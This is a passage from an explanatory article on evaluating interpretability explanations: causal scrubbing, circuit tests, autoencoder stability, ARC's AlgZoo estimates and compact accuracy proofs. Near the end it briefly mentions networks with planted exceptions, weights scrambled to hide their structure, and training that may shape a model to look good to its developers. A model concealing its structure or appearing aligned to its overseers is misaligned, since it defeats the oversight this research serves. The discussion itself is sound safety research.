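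The final scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22. The constant guess would score about 87 percent on the loss-recovered scale. Three of the six hypotheses in the table score below that, two score almost the same, and only the 93 percent hypothesis scores clearly higher. The scale makes weak results look good because its zero point is the loss from shuffling a very confident network's answers, which is much higher than the loss from the constant guess.

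The constant guess is partly an unfair comparison, for the same reason. A network that gives the right answer a probability of one in 10,000 has a loss of 9.2 on that string, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. In a variant of the third hypothesis, the scrubbed network had a loss of 0.56, about the same as the constant guess, but it was right on 87 percent of strings, compared with 74 percent for always answering "unbalanced." The researchers defended their explanation by arguing that the scrubbed network would easily beat a constant guess if someone adjusted the confidence of its outputs.

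So the scores are hard to interpret by themselves. A few months after *Causal Scrubbing* came out, one of its authors wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers. They proposed judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as producing inputs that make the network fail. The test would then use predicted mistakes again, which are easier to interpret than a percentage of loss. A later review by one of the paper's authors went further and called faithful explanations infeasible for anything but toy networks. Others in the same discussion were less pessimistic.

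### Why the inputs for an intervention matter

The choice of inputs limits an internal test just as it limits a test of outputs. The bracket team ran its experiments only on random strings, although the training data had also included deliberately difficult ones, on which the network performed poorly. Few of the random strings had equal counts but the wrong order. The depth head decides the answer on those strings, so an account that described this head badly could still do well on average, as the shallow rule does.

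Averages can hide rare failures even more thoroughly in a language model. Suppose the gap between a circuit's output probabilities and the full model's is 0.1 on nearly every prompt but 5 on one prompt in a thousand. The average gap is then 0.105, and nobody would notice the difference from 0.1. The worst-case search by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso can find such failures. It covered a million combinations of prompts and replacement values, so even a failure rate of one in 10,000 would give 100 cases to examine.

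A report on a circuit should include the worst case, which shows how badly the circuit can fail, and also the average, because the worst case alone doesn't show how often it fails. Neither shows whether the circuit is the right size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns three informal claims into statistical tests: that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and that the circuit has no unnecessary parts.

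The paper applied its tests to six published circuits. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the test for minimality, but others contained many unnecessary parts. For two circuits, removing 20 percent of the connections had little effect on how well they approximated the model. This counts against any claim that every listed connection plays a role, though it doesn't refute the original accounts.

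A minimal circuit can also be incomplete. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested a published circuit for the same Python task by replacing everything outside it with values from other prompts. The circuit gave the model's answer only 34 percent of the time on new prompts. The published circuits for completing names and choosing later years scored 99 percent or more on the measures used for those tasks.

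### Replacement values can favour the wrong circuit

Researchers usually replace the values outside a circuit with zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input, which is called resampling. Redwood Research preferred resampling because zeros and averages can be values that the network never produces. If a head outputs either +1 or −1, its average output is 0, and later parts of the network may respond to 0 in ways unrelated to normal use. An average also removes variation. If a network has a backup that switches on only when a component outputs zero, setting that component to zero makes it look unimportant.

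Resampling has its own problem, according to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* The paper compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that standard search methods had found in language models. For each pair, it tested whether the circuit whose output probabilities were closer to the model's also gave the model's answers more often on new prompts. With resampling, the circuit with the closer probabilities matched the model's answers less often in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the search method.

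These mistakes were usually small. Under resampling, the wrongly preferred circuit was worse by only one or two percentage points on average, and some disagreement is expected because of near-ties. With zeros, the score was wrong in 37.6 to 44.1 percent of pairs, and for one search method the wrongly preferred circuit was worse by nearly 12 points on average.

The paper's explanation is that replacing the outside values changes the conditions in which the circuit operates, and some circuits tolerate this better than others. To test this, the researchers selected 100 wrong preferences that had persisted on new prompts. They restored some of the model's original values outside both circuits, without changing the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the preference, including on prompts they hadn't used in the search. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the eligible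 places was enough.

This is good evidence that replacement values can cause wrong preferences. It doesn't establish how often they are the main cause, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per case and needed only one to work. Their measure of behaviour on new prompts also relies on resampling, so it doesn't directly measure the undisturbed network. Still, a researcher who compares two circuits should repeat the comparison with a different kind of replacement to see whether the result is the same.

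### Readable stand-ins for parts of a network

Many claims about large models come from networks that stand in for parts of them, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder approximates the calculation that one part of a layer performs. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether the features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. In their opening example, replacing one word with a synonym changed the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture.

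They compared the 20 most active features before and after each change. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one, so two lists that share ten features score 10/30, or 0.33. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap was between 0.37 and 0.79, or roughly 11 to 18 shared features, depending on the model and the type of stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap was between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 shared features.

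An unstable list of features doesn't necessarily mean that the stand-in is wrong, because the model itself may process the new sentence differently. Ladner and Althoff found that one-word synonyms changed the underlying model's next-word prediction 21 percent of the time. They therefore measured separately how closely the stand-in followed the model. For a sparse autoencoder, the condition is

|hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every internal value i and every state h in a chosen region

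Here h is the list of internal values at one layer, SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and δ is the largest error allowed. Sampling can only find examples of large errors. Ladner and Althoff used a program that proves an upper limit on the error for every state in the region. They also searched for states with large errors, which gives a lower limit on the maximum error, so the true maximum lies between the two limits.

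The proven limit on the error was below 1 for the first layers of GPT-2. Rewording a sentence changed the model's internal values by similar amounts, so the permitted error is as large as the differences that the features should capture. Errors grew in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with this limit in mind reduced the proven error by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive rewording.

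The guarantee depends on which internal values it covers. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff built a region from the values that sample sentences produce and everything between them. This region includes states that no sentence produces, which may make the limit looser than necessary, and it may leave out states that some other rewording would produce. The guarantees for separate layers don't yet combine into one for the whole model. A proof that the numbers match also wouldn't show that the features were labelled correctly.

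### When several explanations pass every test

Interventions rule out many rival explanations that outputs alone can't, but may still leave more than one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation that would pass the usual tests on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler operations produce XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

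The team first listed the 85 circuits within the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to read its neurons as logical operations that fitted the observed values. They found 536 on average, which gave over 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

A single neuron shows how this can happen. Suppose it outputs the sum of the two inputs:

| Inputs A, B | Neuron's output | "On" above 0.5 | "On" above 1.5 |
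|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | on |

The neuron computes "A or B" with the lower threshold and "A and B" with the higher one. Both interpretations fit all four inputs, and the neuron's outputs give no reason to prefer either.

Méloux and colleagues also tried the reverse approach, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for it inside the network. They swapped the values that were supposed to represent the algorithm's steps and required the network's output to change exactly as the algorithm's output would. They tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. So passing every swap doesn't prove that a network uses the proposed algorithm.

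The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on up to four logical operations at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts probably overstate the difficulty for richer tasks. XOR has only four basic inputs, so there are few ways to test an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, although many researchers would care only about the algorithm. They acknowledge that their networks are toy models but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. As a partial check, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits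 in its last few layers alone.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. In these experiments, many explanations were equally simple, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different one because it used one more neuron. Stricter tests could help, such as requiring an explanation to cover every part of the network, including the parts it would otherwise leave out.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same procedure without choosing an explanation of it. Their method makes variants of one network by altering parts that don't affect the task, so the procedure stays the same. It then checks whether each variant's internal values resemble the original's more than they resemble the other network's. If, over many variants, the resemblance to the original is not consistently closer,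 the score is near 1 and the two procedures are considered the same.

They tested this on hand-built transformers that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that sorted the list scored 0.43 on average against networks that sorted it differently, but 0.01 against networks that looked for duplicates by counting. On the name-completion task, models averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 across the two. The method would let a researcher study a small model and apply the result to a larger one, but someone still has to work out what the shared procedure is. It also relies on an earlier finding about which parts don't matter.

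Méloux and colleagues also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people control the network. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

This reply seems right as long as people use the explanation only for the kinds of prediction they have tested. Someone who only wants to know whether a network will accept a string can treat counting from the left and counting from the right as the same procedure. The two explanations are no longer interchangeable if that person wants to use the network's internal count to find where a string goes wrong. On `())(()`, a count from the left first drops below zero at the string's third symbol, while a count from the right first does so at its fourth. For that purpose, the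 intervention at the start of this section would be worth running.

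## Calculating the error rate from the weights

A network that follows the shallow bracket rule is wrong on 2.6 percent of random strings of length 40. This figure came from counting the strings on which the rule fails, without testing a network. A trained network has weights instead of a written rule, but the weights and the input distribution together also determine its error rate, so a researcher can try to deduce that rate without running the network on any test cases.

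The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights, for practising this. The center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, calls an accuracy figure deduced from the weights a mechanistic estimate. According to its overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, such an estimate must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Low error on 100 random inputs therefore can't be used as evidence of low error on the rest, and a single neuron's behaviour can't be extrapolated from a sample either. The center acknowledges in the overview that it has no precise definition of "mechanistic".

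### A network with ten weights

The networks that the center has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The numbers are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Each network is recurrent and updates its hidden state with every number:

new state = ReLU(A × old state + B × new number)

A and B are sets of weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After reading the last number, the network multiplies the state by a third set of weights, C, to get a score for each position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer.

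The smallest network in the center's case studies reads two numbers, x and then y, and has two hidden neurons. It has four weights in A, two in B and four in C. Its task is to identify the second-largest number, which here is the smaller of the two, and it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

Rescaling the neurons turns the weights in B into +1 and −1 without changing any answers. If x is positive, the neurons then hold x and 0 after the first number. After the second, they hold:

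first neuron = ReLU(y − ax)

second neuron = ReLU(bx − y)

Here a and b come from A, with a at most 1 and b at least 1. Let D be the score for "y is smaller" minus the score for "x is smaller". It equals Q times the second neuron minus P times the first, where P and Q are positive numbers that come from C. D is therefore piecewise linear, which means that it follows a different linear formula depending on which neurons are above zero:

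| Where y lies | Neurons above zero | D |
|---|---|---|
| Above bx | first | P(ax − y) |
| Between ax and bx | both | (aP + bQ)x − (P + Q)y |
| Below ax | second | Q(bx − y) |

In the top row, y is larger than x and D is always negative, so the network is right. It is also right throughout the bottom row. The middle row contains the close calls, where the network is always right only if the two coefficients, aP + bQ and P + Q, are equal. Negative values of x give three more pieces, one of which also contains close calls.

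Training made the coefficients in these two middle pieces equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11). For example, with the invented values a = 0.8, b = 1.201 and P = Q = 1, we get D = 2.001x − 2y, which changes sign at y = 1.0005x instead of y = x. For x = 1 and y = 1.0003, the network therefore wrongly identifies y as smaller.

The error rate follows from some geometry. If each pair is a point on a plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The network errs in the thin wedge between the line y = x and the line where D changes sign. When the coefficients differ by a small fraction ε, the wedge has an angle of about ε/2 radians. There are two wedges, one for positive x and one for negative x, and a full circle is 2π radians:

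error rate ≈ 2 × (ε/2) / 2π = 1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 in 13,000

The calculated error rate is very close to the rate that the Alignment Research Center measured by running the network. The calculation also shows that the network fails on pairs that differ by less than about 0.05 percent.

Calculating the error rate from the weights took only a handful of operations. With sampling instead, testing about 39,000 pairs without finding a mistake would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 13,000, by the rule of three. Measuring the rate to within about 10 percent would require around 100 mistakes, which at that rate would take about 1.3 million pairs.

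### Two standards for an estimate

The center judges mechanistic estimates in two ways. The more practical one is squared error for a given amount of computation. This is the squared difference between the estimated and true accuracy, averaged over many networks, and the benchmark is random sampling with the same amount of computation. For a network that is 95.3 percent accurate, a sample of 1,000 lists typically misses the true figure by

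√(0.953 × 0.047 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

A competing method has to come at least that close using the same compute as 1,000 runs. Averaging over networks is necessary because one estimate could be right by luck. Adding random noise to the original network's weights produces more networks with little compute.

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it receives suitable advice about the network's structure. The center's *Competing with sampling* explains that matching sampling is the most anyone can hope for across all networks, but that the center expects to do much better on trained ones.

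The other standard, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence remains once someone has an explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin flip. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. With no explanation, this result is as surprising as correctly calling 256 coin flips, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

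Suppose someone notices that the last gate is an OR, which gives "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Recording this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The total falls to 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 107 bits. Suppose they then notice that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half. Checking this takes another 22 bits, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates. The total is then 23 bits, with nothing left to explain, because the OR of a statement and its opposite is always true.

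For the ten-weight network, the Alignment Research Center counts as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Sign of each of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in A is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer pieces | 4 |
| Coefficients equal to 1 part in 2^11 in the two middle pieces | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| **Total** | **40** |

The remaining surprise after these checks is close to zero, because the calculation is almost exact. The bit count may be slightly too high, and 36 bits might be enough. In the formulas for D, the larger coefficient in an outer piece depends only on whether a or b is above 1, and the second row already includes that check.

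An explanation counts as full understanding if its total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The center judges, without having measured it, that 40 bits plausibly meets this condition, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal. The standard is still useful because it penalises explanations that only list cases. A lookup table leaves nothing unexplained, but every entry adds to its total surprise.

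### Networks with 32 and 432 weights

The next network reads three numbers, has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, and is 98.5 percent accurate. Checking every linear piece separately would explain this network too crudely, so the researchers used approximate symmetries between its parts to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than they are about the first.

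The third network reads ten numbers with 16 hidden neurons. It has 432 weights and an accuracy of 95.3 percent. Listing the pieces is hopeless, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The researchers looked instead for neurons with simple descriptions and found five:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, not counting the newest.
- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number raised that maximum.
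- Neuron 7 holds the maximum so far minus the newest number.
- Neurons 6 and 1 do the same as neuron 7, but the maximum leaves out one recent number. Neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the newest, and neuron 1 the one before that.

All five descriptions are approximate, and the maximum never counts as less than zero. They follow from the weights. For example, neurons 2 and 4 update approximately like this:

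new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)

new neuron 4 = ReLU(newest number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

After the numbers 3, 1 and 5, neuron 2 holds 3 and neuron 4 holds 2, because the 5 raised the maximum by 2.

Taking the maximum of all the numbers except one is useful for this task. The result is lower than the full maximum only if the omitted number was the largest, and it then equals the second-largest. The researchers built a network by hand that computes such a maximum for each of the ten positions. It has 22 hidden neurons instead of 16 and is 99 percent accurate.

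The hand-built network can't account for most of the trained network's mistakes. The trained network is wrong on 4.7 percent of lists and the hand-built one on about 1 percent. Even if every wrong answer from the hand-built network matched the trained network's, it would reproduce only about 21 percent of the trained network's errors, so its fidelity on errors is low. Its overall fidelity is at most about 96.3 percent, barely above the 95.3 percent for the hypothesis "the network does the task". The hand-built network's accuracy shows that leave-one-out maximums are a good way to do the task, but not that the trained network relies on them throughout.

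The smaller networks also have hand-built versions that are more accurate than the originals. With every weight set to +1 or −1, the ten-weight network makes no mistakes. That version doesn't explain the trained network's error rate of 1 in 13,000 either. The explanation came from the trained weights, including the small mismatch that the hand-built version removes.

The researchers haven't calculated the error rate of the 432-weight network from its weights. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so they are hard to describe one at a time. The researchers also haven't matched most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones or worked out how the small errors in their descriptions add up. Those small errors could be what causes the network's mistakes.

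### Attempts since January 2026

The center challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Readers of *AlgZoo* soon posted partial analyses. One reader found that the values passed on by neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation, though only about 95 percent for some subsets of inputs. The reader called this far from a complete explanation because it left out most of the neurons and how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

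Another reader set every number except the two largest to zero, and the accuracy rose to 100 percent. The errors must therefore depend on the eight smaller numbers, so even an accurate description of how the network handles two numbers can't predict the errors. The same reader found that removing almost any neuron badly damaged the network, and described how the hidden state moves along a spiral that encodes position.

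Someone replied to ask whether the reader could use this to estimate the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader then worked out which neurons are above zero at each step. Once those are known, the network is linear and its steps combine into a single calculation. The posted formulas take only two numbers as input, so they don't yet cover the lists on which the network fails. Nobody in the comments estimates the 95.3 percent accuracy from the weights.

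The center itself has made more progress on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated the average output of plain layered networks with random weights, given random inputs, by following the distribution of values through the network. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, its average after ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, so no sampling is needed. In later layers the values only roughly follow bell curves, so the method also tracks correlations between neurons and departures from the bell shape. Tracking more of these reduces the error but takes more computation.

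With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions of the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was larger for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N samples require, the method sometimes came within 30 percent of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than 1 in N. N samples would almost certainly include no such event. In practice, the method often takes longer than sampling because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code for real hardware.

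These results don't carry over to the 432-weight network. The method works because random weights keep the distributions of values close to bell curves, and training can create specific departures from that shape that the method doesn't track. The center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

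Because a mechanistic estimate can be wrong, a stricter alternative is to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this is practical only for very small tasks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network's procedure could make such proofs shorter.

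Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, and copies what it attends to.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Gross and colleagues showed that a proof doesn't need to check them all. Take the list 12, 50, 7, 31. If the network is right on every list that keeps the maximum, 50, and the last number, 31, and uses at most one of the other values, such as 50, 12, 12, 31, then it must also be right on the original. Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size:

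| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with up to three different numbers | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of how attention works | about 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third takes a sixteenth as many operations as the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. Shorter proofs therefore give looser bounds, meaning that the proven figure is further from the real one. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the description of attention more closely. This suggests that proofs can be used to measure how faithful an explanation is.

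The shorter proofs fall short of full accuracy mostly because they have to assume the worst possible value for everything they don't explain, not because the networks make mistakes. Suppose a hundred small terms can each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are random, the total is typically about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors could multiply across parts of the network until the proven accuracy was practically zero.

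This kind of proof also bounds accuracy rather than measuring fidelity. It guarantees that the network is right on at least 95.3 percent of lists, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining lists the network gets wrong, and the network gets almost all of them right. Causal scrubbing makes a similar substitution but uses random values instead of the worst ones, so its scores are less pessimistic but don't provide a guarantee.

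Later work extended the proofs to harder tasks. The networks of Gross and colleagues contained only attention, whereas *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied the MLP, the other main part of a transformer layer, in a network that adds numbers as on a clock face. It aimed to bound the MLP's behaviour in time proportional to the number of weights, without trying every input. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), proofs for this and related algebraic tasks have given useful bounds, and more detailed explanations gave better ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the approach can grade causal explanations from any source, so a researcher could also apply it to a hypothesis that began as a guess.

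### Whether either method can reach large models

One objection is that neither proofs nor mechanistic estimates work yet on the systems people most want to understand. A language model with 8 billion weights is over 18 million times as large as the network the center failed to explain.

The Alignment Research Center replies that this is why researchers should start with small networks. Large language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely should first be able to understand a network that does only this. The center thinks the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. This is a good reason to work on small networks, but it isn't evidence that the methods will scale. It is also a weaker reason for people who only want to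 predict a few kinds of failure.

The Alignment Research Center helped fund the work by Gross and colleagues, but it largely agrees with the objection on proofs. It considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks, because a proof must rule out every way the parts could interact. It prefers to assume that there is no hidden structure unless someone has pointed it out. People reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst cases with typical ones. When the center did this for the network that finds the largest of four numbers, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

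However, an overlooked structure can make the estimate wrong. This could happen with Acelas's network, which has five planted exceptions. Someone could even scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that no practical analysis would reveal more than its outputs do. To address this, the Alignment Research Center proposes watching a network during training and recording each structure as it forms. This part of the plan is still vague. Its overview says that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of it, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

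Language models are harder to handle than the number-list networks because nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of prompts that people send to a chatbot. The center would estimate that distribution from real examples and deduce only the model's behaviour from its weights. It argues that this is safe because nothing has shaped the prompts to look good to the model's developers, as training may have done to the model. It has spent very little time on the details.
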